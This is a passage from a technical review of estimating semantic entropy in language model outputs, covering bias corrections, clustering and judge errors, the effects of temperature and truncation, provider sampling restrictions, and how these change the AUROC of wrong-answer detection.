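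The hybrid estimator sometimes greatly overestimated entropy. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3 almost always gave the same answer. Only two meanings appeared among the 100 samples, and both appeared in the first ten. The reference entropy was below 0.05 nats, but the hybrid estimate was about ten times as high. A nine-to-one split in the first ten samples would produce an estimate of 0.53 nats.

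### Is 100 answers enough for a reference?

The reference is itself an estimate. It uses the probability-weighted version of semantic entropy, which is biased low for the same reason as the others, because it gives unseen meanings a probability of zero. If a question has 50 equally likely meanings, the plug-in bias at N = 100 is still about a quarter of a nat. The plug-in's real errors are therefore probably larger than those in the table. It is harder to tell whether the hybrid's are too, because an estimate above the reference could be closer to the true entropy or further from it.

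McCabe and colleagues defend their choice by showing that each new batch of ten answers adds little information well before the hundredth answer. This is reasonable evidence for questions with a few likely answers, but weaker for long-tailed questions, where each batch can add little even while many rare meanings remain unseen. In the simulation by Bastos and Montalvão, even 1,000 samples left most outcomes unseen.

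Weighting by probability did not help at the usual small sample sizes either. The weighted version fell short of the reference by almost the same amount as the plug-in, and the two methods assigned nearly identical probabilities to the clusters on average. The model's probabilities helped in one situation, when a very rare meaning appeared in the sample by chance, because the weighted version could give it less weight.

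McCabe and colleagues also confuse two quantities in their theory. They define coverage as the share of possible meanings that appear in the sample, but Good–Turing estimates the total probability of the meanings that appear. For a prompt with one meaning at probability 0.80 and twenty at 0.01 each, ten answers reveal on average 14% of the meanings but 82% of the probability. Chao–Shen needs the second quantity. The hybrid uses the Good–Turing estimate when it is larger than the eigenvalue count. Otherwise it uses the eigenvalue count, and the shrinking factor no longer clearly estimates either quantity. The hybrid's success is empirical and has little theoretical support.

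In a simulation the true entropy is known, so no reference sample is needed. McCabe and Huang simulated 72 distributions with between 2 and 50 outcomes, drawing ten samples each time. When a distribution had more than ten outcomes, Chao–Shen's bias was among the lowest and its variance among the highest, while the plug-in estimator had the reverse. Their estimator, SENECA, had the lowest average error in those cases for all eight families of distribution. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen meanings, by looking for a value that a sample of ten would miss on average if that value were correct.

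For the split of six, two, one and one, with the number of unseen meanings correctly set to one, this method estimates the missing mass at 0.13, compared with 0.20 from Good–Turing and a true value of 0.04. The entropy estimate improves only from 1.42 to 1.41, because most of the overshoot comes from dividing each meaning's contribution by its chance of appearing in the sample. Another follow-up, *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), blends the Good–Turing and network approaches gradually instead of switching between them, and finds the largest gains at the smallest sample sizes.

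A more accurate entropy estimate does not guarantee better detection of wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by AUROC. The hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth, but Chao–Shen and the plug-in were statistically indistinguishable, both in a group ranked seventh to eleventh. The eigenvalue count and the hybrid's estimate of the number of meanings did better than any of the entropy estimates they were built to improve. Researchers who only need to rank answers may therefore do better with a count of meanings, while those who report entropies or set a threshold on them have more reason to correct the bias.

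### Using the model's own probabilities

If the model reveals its token probabilities, it is better to leave them unnormalised. The probabilities of the distinct answers in the sample add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of the answers that did not appear. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) build their score on this remainder in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Their example is a question about whose coronation a William Walton march was written for. The five sampled answers have a total probability of 80% in one scenario and 40% in the other, divided among them in the same proportions. Ordinary semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both. (The paper prints 2 bits, which is the entropy over wordings.) The evidential version is 1.27 nats in the first scenario and 1.52 in the second.

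The method adds a category for "any other answer" and spreads the remaining probability equally over all the categories, because an unseen answer might be a new wording of a meaning already seen. It also splits the probability of a vague answer between its possible meanings. For example, "Queen Elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or someone else.

Suppose each meaning in the running example has only one wording, and the sample contains A, B, C and D, whose probabilities add up to 0.96. The method splits the remaining 0.04 equally among five categories, which gives an entropy of 1.09 nats. Normalising the four probabilities instead would give 1.02 nats, so the method recovers about half of the shortfall.

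Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the score with five answers per prompt on ten models and four question sets. It beat each of seven alternatives in significantly more than half of the 40 experiments, but the gains were modest. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7b, its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.817 for semantic entropy, each with a margin of error above 0.02. Among instruction-tuned models alone, its advantage over the strongest competitor was not significant. They did not compare the score with a reference entropy, so its better detection does not show that it estimates entropy more accurately.

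The approach works only for short answers. A long answer has a tiny probability even when most of the model's probability falls on one meaning, because that meaning can be worded in many ways. The remainder is then close to one for every prompt and provides very little information. The experiments also truncated sampling with top-p 0.9 and top-k 50. Unless the token probabilities are rescaled to match, the remainder includes the probability of answers that could never have been drawn.

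### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian estimator begins with a prior belief about the probabilities of the meanings and updates it with the sampled answers. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Dirichlet prior, which acts as if each of the K possible meanings had already appeared α times. If meaning j appears $c_j$ times in the sample, the expected entropy is

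$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\, \psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. Unseen meanings count too, with $c_j = 0$. The result depends strongly on K. For the split of six, two, one and one with α = 1, it is 1.13 nats if K = 4, 1.27 if K = 5 and 1.82 if K = 10.

K is unknown for a real prompt, so Ciosek and colleagues average over a range of values, weighting each by how often that number of meanings occurred in a separate training set. This makes sense if the new prompts resemble the training prompts. But the counts of meanings in the training set also come from finite samples, so they are probably too low.

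The model's probabilities reduce this dependence on the prior. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct sampled wordings together, so the method rules out any distribution over meanings that violates this. In the running example with one wording per meaning, a sample containing A, B, C and D leaves only 0.04 of the probability to allocate. If K = 5, the entropy must lie between 1.00 and 1.15 nats, whatever the prior. The constraint also lets the method work with a single answer. The plug-in estimate from one answer is always zero, but an answer with a probability of 0.95 indicates a much lower entropy than one with a probability of 0.05.

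The method also measures how uncertain its estimate is, so it can draw more answers for difficult prompts. It stops when the variance of the belief falls below a chosen level (the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round). Ciosek and colleagues report that it needed 59% as many answers as the *Nature* method to reach the same AUROC. As with the evidential score, this is mainly evidence that the method needs fewer answers for detection.

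### Steering the answers apart

A different approach is to change which answers are sampled. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, penalise each possible next token according to how closely the unfinished answer matches one already drawn:

$$\log \tilde q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

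Here S is the set of earlier answers, E is an entailment score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The answers no longer come from the model's distribution, so each receives a weight of p/q, its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steered sampler.

Suppose steering halves the probability of meaning A in the running example, from 0.60 to 0.30, and raises the others in proportion. Each A answer then gets a weight of 2, and every other answer gets a weight of 0.57. The chance that E is missing from ten answers falls from 66% to 48%. Steering therefore reduces the missing mass but doesn't correct for what remains, because the weights are rescaled to add up to one and a meaning that doesn't appear still counts for nothing.

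With 16 answers per prompt, Park and Cho found more clusters than with ordinary sampling, and usually a higher AUROC. For Llama 3 8B, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. However, the uneven weights make the estimate noisier, as a smaller sample would. The effective sample size stayed above 40% of the actual one, so 16 answers could be equivalent to as few as six or seven. The answers also cannot be generated in parallel, because each depends on the earlier ones.

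### When the clusters are wrong

All these corrections take the clusters as given. The entropy rises if the clustering model puts answers with the same meaning in different clusters (a false split) and falls if it puts answers with different meanings together (a false merge). *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions, where most errors were false splits of long-winded refusals. McCabe and colleagues found lower accuracy on POTATO when they compared their clustering model with a human annotator. Even on questions where all the answers had the same meaning, the model agreed with the annotator on only 89% of pairs. If it separates one of ten such answers from the rest, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 nats when it should be zero.

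False splits can hide the sampling bias. Suppose the clustering model puts one in six A answers into a separate cluster, splitting A's probability of 0.60 into 0.50 and 0.10. The average plug-in estimate at N = 10 then rises from 0.93 to 1.15 nats, which matches the true entropy. The estimator would look unbiased because its two errors cancel, and correcting only the sampling bias would make the estimate worse. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that false splits can bias the final result upwards, but they did not test their estimator with other clustering methods.

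False merges are harder to repair, since a single cluster contains no sign that anything is missing. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports an extreme case in code generation, where entailment-based clustering put all the answers in one cluster for more than 80% of Python and SQL prompts. The plug-in and Chao–Shen estimates are both zero for such prompts, and entropy based on these clusters detected incorrect code little better than chance. Grouping programs by functional equivalence produced many more clusters and better detection.

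### How a noisy judge limits estimation

If a judge's error rates are known, an estimator can in principle correct for them. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments* (Yu and Liu, 2026) works out how well any estimator could do this. In the paper's model, a judge compares every pair among n answers and declares a pair equivalent with probability q + Δ if the meanings match and q if they do not. The errors are independent, q and Δ are known, and there are at most K possible meanings. A small Δ means the judge can barely tell matching pairs from non-matching ones.

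Their estimator works from the pairwise verdicts (1 or 0) without assigning answers to clusters. It subtracts q from each verdict and divides by Δ. The result averages 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest. To estimate the probability that k random answers all share a meaning, $\sum_c p_c^k$, the estimator multiplies these numbers along links that connect k answers, then averages the products over many such groups. The sums for k = 2 up to K determine the probabilities of the meanings, and so the entropy.

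Rare meanings make this difficult because they hardly affect the sums. In the running example, E accounts for 0.4% of the probability that two answers match, but 11% of the entropy. The entropy estimate can therefore be far off even when the sums are nearly right.

The main theorem concerns a judge so weak that nΔ² tends to zero as the number of answers, n, grows. The best achievable worst-case squared error then depends on $n^K \Delta^{2K-2}$. An estimator can drive this error to zero if that quantity grows without limit, but no estimator using the judge's verdicts can do so if it stays bounded. Each additional meaning that may be rare, beyond the first, also makes the error fall more slowly. When Δ shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$, estimation succeeds only if γ is below K/(2K − 2), which is 3/4 for three meanings and 5/8 for five.

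Uneven judge errors can make semantic entropy harder to estimate. In *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026), the same researchers let the judge recognise some meanings more reliably than others. The limit for three meanings falls from 3/4 to 5/8 in almost every case, even if the judge is at least as good on every meaning as before. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) allow false matches to be more common between some pairs of meanings than others, and find limits of 2/3 or 5/8 for the classes of judge they analyse.

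These results do not rule out estimating semantic entropy with today's judges. A judge that accepts 90% of matching pairs and 5% of non-matching ones has Δ = 0.85, so nΔ² is about 7 for ten answers, far from the weak regime. For a judge of fixed quality, the estimation error can also vanish in theory as the number of answers grows. But the theory assumes that the judge's error rates are known and its mistakes are independent. A researcher would have to measure those rates on answers with known meanings, and a real judge that misreads one long refusal is likely to misread it in every comparison.

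## What do temperature and truncation do to the quantity being estimated?

Drawing more answers improves an estimate made from too few, but it doesn't correct for a change in temperature or truncation. Such a change alters the quantity being estimated, so extra answers only bring the estimate closer to a different number.

In the running example, the true entropy is 1.15 nats at T = 1 but only 0.51 at T = 0.5. With 100 answers at T = 0.5, the plug-in estimate averages about 0.02 nats below the entropy at T = 0.5 and about two-thirds of a nat below the entropy at T = 1. With ten answers at T = 1, it averages 0.93 nats. For estimating the entropy at T = 1, ten answers at that temperature are therefore better than any number at T = 0.5.

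### How entropy changes with temperature for a single choice

The effect is easiest to calculate when each answer is a single token and each meaning has only one possible token. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token i at T = 1, and let $q_i$ be its probability at temperature T. Writing β for 1/T,

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j^{\beta}$$

Since $\ln q_i = \beta \ln p_i - \ln Z$, the entropy of the tempered distribution is

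$$H = \ln Z - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p]$$

where the average is over the tempered probabilities. Differentiating ln Z with respect to β gives $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p]$, and differentiating $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p]$ gives the variance of ln p under q. The two averages then cancel:

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\ln p) = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\ln p)$$

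Because β = 1/T, its derivative with respect to T is −1/T², and so

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(\ln p)}{T^3}$$

A variance is never negative, so the entropy of a single choice never falls as the temperature rises. It stays constant only if all the options are equally likely.

| Settings | A | B | C | D | E | True entropy (nats) | Chance that five answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
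| T = 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.096 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.51 | 48% |
| T = 0.7 | 0.743 | 0.155 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.84 | 23% |
| T = 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 1.15 | 8% |
| T = 2 | 0.392 | 0.226 | 0.168 | 0.113 | 0.101 | 1.48 | 1% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0.659 | 0.220 | 0.121 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 13% |

When all five answers agree, the plug-in estimate is zero. At T = 0.5 this happens almost half the time, and the estimate is then the same as for a prompt with only one possible answer.

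The division by T³ makes entropy especially sensitive to temperature when T is low. In the running example, the slope is 0.13 nats per unit of temperature at T = 2, 0.75 at T = 1 and 1.86 at T = 0.5. A difference of 0.1 between two studies' temperatures therefore changes entropy much more near T = 0.5 than near T = 2.

Temperature can also change which of two prompts looks more uncertain. A prompt with two equally likely meanings has an entropy of 0.69 nats at every temperature. The running example's entropy is higher than that at T = 1 and lower at T = 0.5. Changing the temperature can therefore alter the AUROC even with unlimited samples.

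### What truncation removes

Top-p = 0.9 keeps A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.91, and removes D and E. After the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the entropy is 0.86 nats. A system that abstains when its entropy estimate is above 1 nat would become more likely to answer as it drew more samples, because the estimate would converge to 0.86.

Entropy changes smoothly with temperature but jumps with top-p. In the running example, it is 0.86 nats for any top-p between 0.81 and 0.91 and rises to 1.02 at 0.92, when D enters the set. At a top-p of 0.8, which Liang and colleagues used, only A and B remain and the entropy is 0.56.

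The order in which temperature and truncation are applied also matters. If the software applies T = 2 and then top-p = 0.9, the flattened distribution needs all five meanings to reach 0.9, so truncation removes none of them and the entropy is 1.48 nats. If the software truncates first, it removes D and E, and the entropy is 1.04 nats. Two studies could therefore report identical settings but estimate different quantities.

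### Why longer answers are harder

Most answers have more than one token, and the software applies the temperature to each token in turn. This differs from tempering the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a model has to name the author of a quotation, and each name has two tokens. It begins with "Jane" 40% of the time, always followed by "Austen". Otherwise it begins with "Charles" and continues with "Dickens", "Darwin" or "Lamb", each equally likely.

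| Answer | T = 1 | Each token at T = 0.5 | Whole answers at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Charles Darwin | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Charles Lamb | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.15 |

"Jane Austen" is the most likely answer at T = 1. Lowering the temperature at each token makes it less likely, because "Charles" is a more likely first token than "Jane" and the lower temperature increases that advantage without taking later tokens into account. Applying the lower temperature to the probabilities of whole answers instead makes "Jane Austen" more likely.

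Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ, and they call the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception. With α = 1/T, the weights that the two procedures give to a possible first token are

$$\text{each token: } \Big(\sum p(\text{answer})\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{whole answers: } \sum p(\text{answer})^{\alpha}$$

where both sums run over all the answers that begin with that token. In the example α is 2. "Jane" gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 either way. "Charles" gets (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36 when the software tempers each token, but only 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12 when it tempers whole answers.

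*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) expresses the difference as a formula for the probability of a complete answer y under token-level tempering:

$$r(y) = \frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Here $Z_t$ is the divisor that makes the tempered probabilities at step t add up to one, and it depends on the tokens already written. In the example, $Z_2 = 1$ after "Jane" and $Z_2 = 1/3$ after "Charles", so dividing by $Z_2$ raises the probability of every answer that begins with "Charles". Tempering whole answers would instead divide every answer's probability by the same number.

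Tempering whole answers, which ordinary temperature settings don't do, takes much more computation than tempering each token. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) explains that choosing even the next token correctly requires a sum over every possible continuation. To improve reasoning, Karan and Du approximate the result with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It repeatedly rewrites the answer from a random position onwards, then accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the two versions are.

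### Entropy can fall as temperature rises

Each name in the example is a different meaning, so the bottom row of the table is also the semantic entropy. Lowering the per-token temperature from 1 to 0.5 increases the entropy from 1.33 to 1.38 nats, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 1.29, whereas the single-choice formula predicts that entropy rises with temperature.

The chain rule for entropy explains why. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to write the entropy of an answer as a sum over tokens, where each term is the average uncertainty about the next token given the earlier ones. At T = 1, the first token contributes 0.67 nats and the second 0.66. At T = 0.5, the first token's contribution falls to 0.62, but the second's rises to 0.76 because the model generates "Charles" more often and the surname after "Charles" is uncertain.

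A similar reversal can happen with one-token answers if several tokens share a meaning. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" at probability 0.4, or with one of six tokens that all mean no, each at 0.1. The entropy over meanings falls from 0.67 nats at T = 1 to 0.56 at T = 2, because the total probability of "no" rises from 60% to 75%. The entropy over the seven tokens still rises with temperature, as the formula implies. At T = 0.5, "yes" becomes the majority answer, with 73%.

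Truncation can distort the answer distribution in this example even more. Setting min-p to 0.3 removes every token with a probability below 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, including all six ways of saying no. The model then always answers "yes" and has an entropy of zero, although it originally gave "no" a probability of 60%.

These examples are deliberately extreme. Kuhn and colleagues found more varied answers at higher temperatures, so entropy probably usually rises with temperature. But it may not rise for a given prompt, and there is no general formula for converting an entropy measured at one temperature into the entropy at another.

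### Undoing a temperature change

A researcher with answers from one temperature can sometimes estimate the entropy at another by importance weighting, the method Park and Cho used to correct for steering. To recover the distribution at T = 1, each answer gets a weight equal to its probability at T = 1 divided by its probability under the settings that produced it:

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{r(y)} = p(y)^{1-\alpha}\prod_t Z_t$$

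Each cluster's share of the total weight then replaces its share of the answers. This requires the model's token probabilities both with and without the temperature applied. It also requires every answer possible at T = 1 to have a non-zero chance under the settings in use. Any temperature above zero meets that condition, because raising a positive probability to a power never makes it zero.

An estimate that meets the condition can still be imprecise. In the running example, answers drawn at T = 0.5 get a weight of 0.69 if they mean A and 10.4 if they mean E. These uneven weights reduce the effective sample size to about 48% of the actual sample size. Lowering the temperature also makes rare meanings harder to find. A 95% chance of seeing E at least once requires about 74 answers at T = 1 but 778 at T = 0.5.

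The problem compounds as answers get longer. If an answer involved 20 independent choices, each as spread out as the running example, the effective sample size would be about one for every 2.3 million answers drawn at T = 0.5. Importance weighting is therefore practical only for short answers or small changes in temperature.

Reweighting from a higher temperature to a lower one is easier. In the running example, reweighting answers from T = 1 to T = 0.5 produces no weight above 1.44 and an effective sample size of 77%. Researchers who want results at several temperatures are therefore usually better off drawing answers at the highest one, unless it is so high that the text becomes incoherent.

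Truncation does not meet the condition. Under top-p = 0.9, D and E have zero probability, so their weights would require dividing by zero, and no sample would contain either answer to reweight. Karan and Du's algorithm similarly requires the procedure that proposes new answers to be able to produce every answer the target distribution allows.

Reweighting can still correct the relative probabilities of the answers that remain after truncation. If the original token probabilities are available, the researcher can also calculate how much probability was removed at each step. But the sample contains no evidence of what the model would have written after a removed token, or whether those answers would have differed in meaning from the sampled ones.

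Truncation losses compound across tokens. Top-p = 0.9 removes at most 10% of the probability at any one step, but over 20 tokens it can remove up to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of the model's T = 1 probability over whole answers. Many of the lost answers may be rewordings of surviving ones, so the effect on semantic entropy could be much smaller.

### Which temperature is the right one?

The argument for sampling at T = 1 without truncation is that it leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Researchers don't have to choose a setting, and two studies of the same model estimate the same quantity. This argument is most convincing for a base model, because training only to predict text rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs.

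There is less reason to treat the spread of a model's distribution at T = 1 as a measure of its knowledge if the model has had further training. Karan and Du review evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check, concentrates its reasoning on routes that already had high probability under the base model. The distribution at T = 1 is still the model's own after this training, but it partly reflects what the developer rewarded.

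Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* also strongly recommends T = 1 for Gemini 3 models, because their reasoning is optimised for that default. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on mathematical and reasoning tasks. This advice concerns answer quality and does not establish that the spread of answers at T = 1 is the best measure of uncertainty.

Others may care mainly about the system people use. If a clinic runs a model at T = 0.2, the entropy at T = 0.2 describes how much its answers will vary from one request to the next. In the running example, the clinic would get A in 99.6% of its answers. The low entropy correctly measures consistency, but it does not reflect the 40% probability the model gives to other meanings at T = 1. A clinic that wants to detect wrong answers might therefore do better to draw its extra answers at a higher temperature than it uses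 for patients.

A third option is to tune the temperature on questions with known answers. Kuhn and colleagues chose 0.5 this way, and Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues adjust the temperature of the token probabilities to improve calibration. If the score is meant to catch errors, it makes sense to choose the temperature that catches the most. But tuning needs labelled questions that resemble the real ones, and the best value may not transfer to another model or task.

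Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, ask a model repeatedly for facts about foods and accept a value when enough of its responses agree. They argue that this does not require a particular temperature, as long as sampling is random enough for answers to differ but not so random that noise obscures the model's real alternatives.

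That may be enough for ranking, but it does not determine where to set a threshold. For open-ended answers, their rule requires 90% agreement to accept an answer. Given enough samples, the running example would fail this test at T = 1, where 60% of answers mean A, and pass it at T = 0.4, where 92% do, even though both temperatures avoid the extremes.

The choice of temperature and truncation should depend on what the score is for, and a score computed for one purpose can't replace a score computed for another. An entropy reported as a property of a model should be estimated from samples drawn at T = 1 without truncation. A claim about a product's consistency should be based on samples drawn with the product's own settings. For detecting errors, any temperature is defensible if it works on questions that weren't used to choose it.

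### Settings the user cannot control

Researchers can no longer choose the temperature on many commercial models. Izzard and colleagues ran their study on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, whose temperature is fixed at 1. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error returned for a requested temperature of 0.2. A table compiled by users in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling parameters, except GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also return token log-probabilities only at that setting, so users cannot reweight the answers while the model is reasoning.

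Google has deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The API ignores these parameters for now, but Google plans to return an error when they are set in future model generations. Gemini 3 models also do not support the parameter for requesting several answers at once, so ten answers take ten requests.

Anthropic has made similar changes. The Ruby software reference on RubyDoc.info lists top-p and top-k as unsupported for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting temperature, top-p or top-k can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The same request may behave differently through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which will ignore all three parameters for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

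For research, it is safer for a system to return an error than to ignore a parameter. Someone who compared T = 0.5 with T = 1 on Gemini 3.6 Flash would sample from the same distribution both times and might conclude that temperature makes no difference.

One advantage of fixed settings is that everyone who studies the model uses the same ones. But the provider may change them later, and a stated temperature of 1 does not rule out truncation elsewhere in the system. Researchers who need to vary the settings can use models with downloadable weights, although the results may not carry over to commercial models.

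Watermarking may also affect repeated samples. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that text from three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a statistical watermark. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes one way such a watermark can work, in which a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom seed that influences the choice of the next token. If nothing else affected the seed, repeated requests with the same prompt would tend to get the same answer, and the samples would not be independent. A provider can avoid this by adding fresh randomness, so we can't conclude from the watermark alone that repeated samples from these models are unreliable.

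### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often cannot see or disable it. Reasoning is always on in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In Haiku 5.5 it is on by default, and the interface omits the text unless the user asks for a summary. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the model decides when and how much to reason.

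If z is a chain of reasoning and y is the final answer to prompt x, the probability of the answer is an average over all possible chains:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the model's reasoning in the running example always determines its final answer. The reasoning leads to A in 60% of runs, to B in 20%, and so on, and the tokens of the final answer then have probabilities close to 1. The entropy across complete runs is still 1.15 nats, but a method based on those token probabilities within a single run would find almost no uncertainty.

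Repeated sampling can detect this uncertainty only if the model generates new reasoning for each sample. Ten final answers sampled from the same chain of reasoning would nearly always agree, so changing the temperature for the final answer alone would have almost no effect. Changing it during the reasoning would affect a sequence of perhaps thousands of tokens, and the single-choice formula is little help in predicting the result.

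For models with adjustable reasoning effort, that setting helps define the quantity being estimated, just as temperature does. Izzard and colleagues set gpt-5-mini to its minimal reasoning effort, and a higher setting could have produced a different distribution of answers at the same temperature.

### Why answers still vary at T = 0

Anthropic warns users of its API that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at T = 0, although in theory a model at that setting always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

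One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models add up huge numbers of terms, usually at lower precision. Servers also process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware groups the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

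Other causes come from how a provider runs the model. Requests may go to different hardware, or the provider may update its software between requests. Some models send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. If an expert has limited capacity, other users' tokens in the same batch can affect which expert handles a given token.

Choosing the single most likely token can magnify these tiny differences. Suppose the logits of the two most likely tokens differ by 0.001, and a rounding error reverses their order. At T = 1, each token's probability changes by about 0.0005 if all other tokens have negligible probability. At T = 0, the model switches from one token to the other, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. This can even turn an answer into a refusal.

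Variation at T = 0 is therefore a poor substitute for sampling at a higher temperature. It appears only where the model's top options are nearly tied, and its frequency depends partly on server load. Requests in the same batch may share rounding errors, so their answers cannot be treated as independent draws. In the running example, A is three times as likely as B, a gap far too large for rounding to reverse. All ten answers at T = 0 would have meaning A, and the estimated entropy would be zero, however much probability the model gave to the other four meanings.

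## How much do temperature and sample count change the detection of wrong answers?

Temperature and sample count can change an entropy estimate a lot without changing how well it detects wrong answers. Experiments usually measure detection by AUROC. In the studies below, changing the temperature shifted the AUROC by about 0.01 to more than 0.1, while sampling more answers shifted it by a few hundredths at most. For comparison, the AUROC of semantic entropy in the 2024 *Nature* paper was on average 0.10 higher than that of entropy of wordings.

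### Why no single temperature is best

As the temperature approaches zero, every sample repeats the greedy answer. All the scores are zero, so every comparison between a wrong answer and a right one is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. At a very high temperature, the answers turn into random strings that nearly all differ, so every score is at its maximum of ln N and the AUROC is again 0.5. The best temperature is in between and depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are for the questions being asked.

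*Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed temperatures between 0.1 and 1 to find the best one for four models on four question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real search queries), SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). With semantic entropy as the score, Falcon-40B did best at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on SVAMP. The smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct did best on TriviaQA at 1.0, the top of the range, so its best temperature may be higher still. Some of this variation must be noise, since neighbouring temperatures give similar results and chance can decide which comes first, but no single temperature did well everywhere.

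Individual questions vary even more than question sets do. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2, and recorded how often the model was right. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer was right, the success rate began at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. If the greedy answer was wrong, the success rate began at zero, climbed to a single peak and then fell. The temperature at the peak varied widely between questions, and its average also shifted with their difficulty.

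These curves describe success rather than uncertainty, but they suggest that a good temperature for detection is high enough that questions with wrong greedy answers produce a mixture of answers, and low enough that questions with right greedy answers mostly do not. Because the curves differ so much, any one temperature will be too low for some questions and too high for others.

### Two tasks that pull in opposite directions

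Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight models on function calls, which are fixed-format instructions that other software carries out, such as an order to transfer money. They graded the greedy call and sampled ten more to measure uncertainty. They counted two calls as equivalent if both passed the same arguments, in any order, to the same function. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy on the four main tasks combined, and the range of changes across all ten overlapping test sets.

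| Temperature | AUROC, main tasks combined | Change from T = 1, all test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0 to +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.74 | −0.03 to +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −0.03 to +0.02 |

Detection improves and then worsens as temperature rises, as the two extremes would suggest, and it peaks well above the usual settings. Using T = 0.5, as in the 2023 semantic entropy paper, would have lowered the detection score by 0.05 on the combined tasks and by 0.09 on the simplest one.

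For short factual questions, Lamb and colleagues found the reverse. The table below shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again using ten samples and grading the greedy answer. The last column uses a temperature they fitted to each question set.

| Question set | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
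| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

Here T = 0.5 beats T = 1 by 0.06 to 0.08. Temperature doesn't change the greedy answer, so the same answers are right and wrong in every column, and the whole difference comes from the uncertainty scores.

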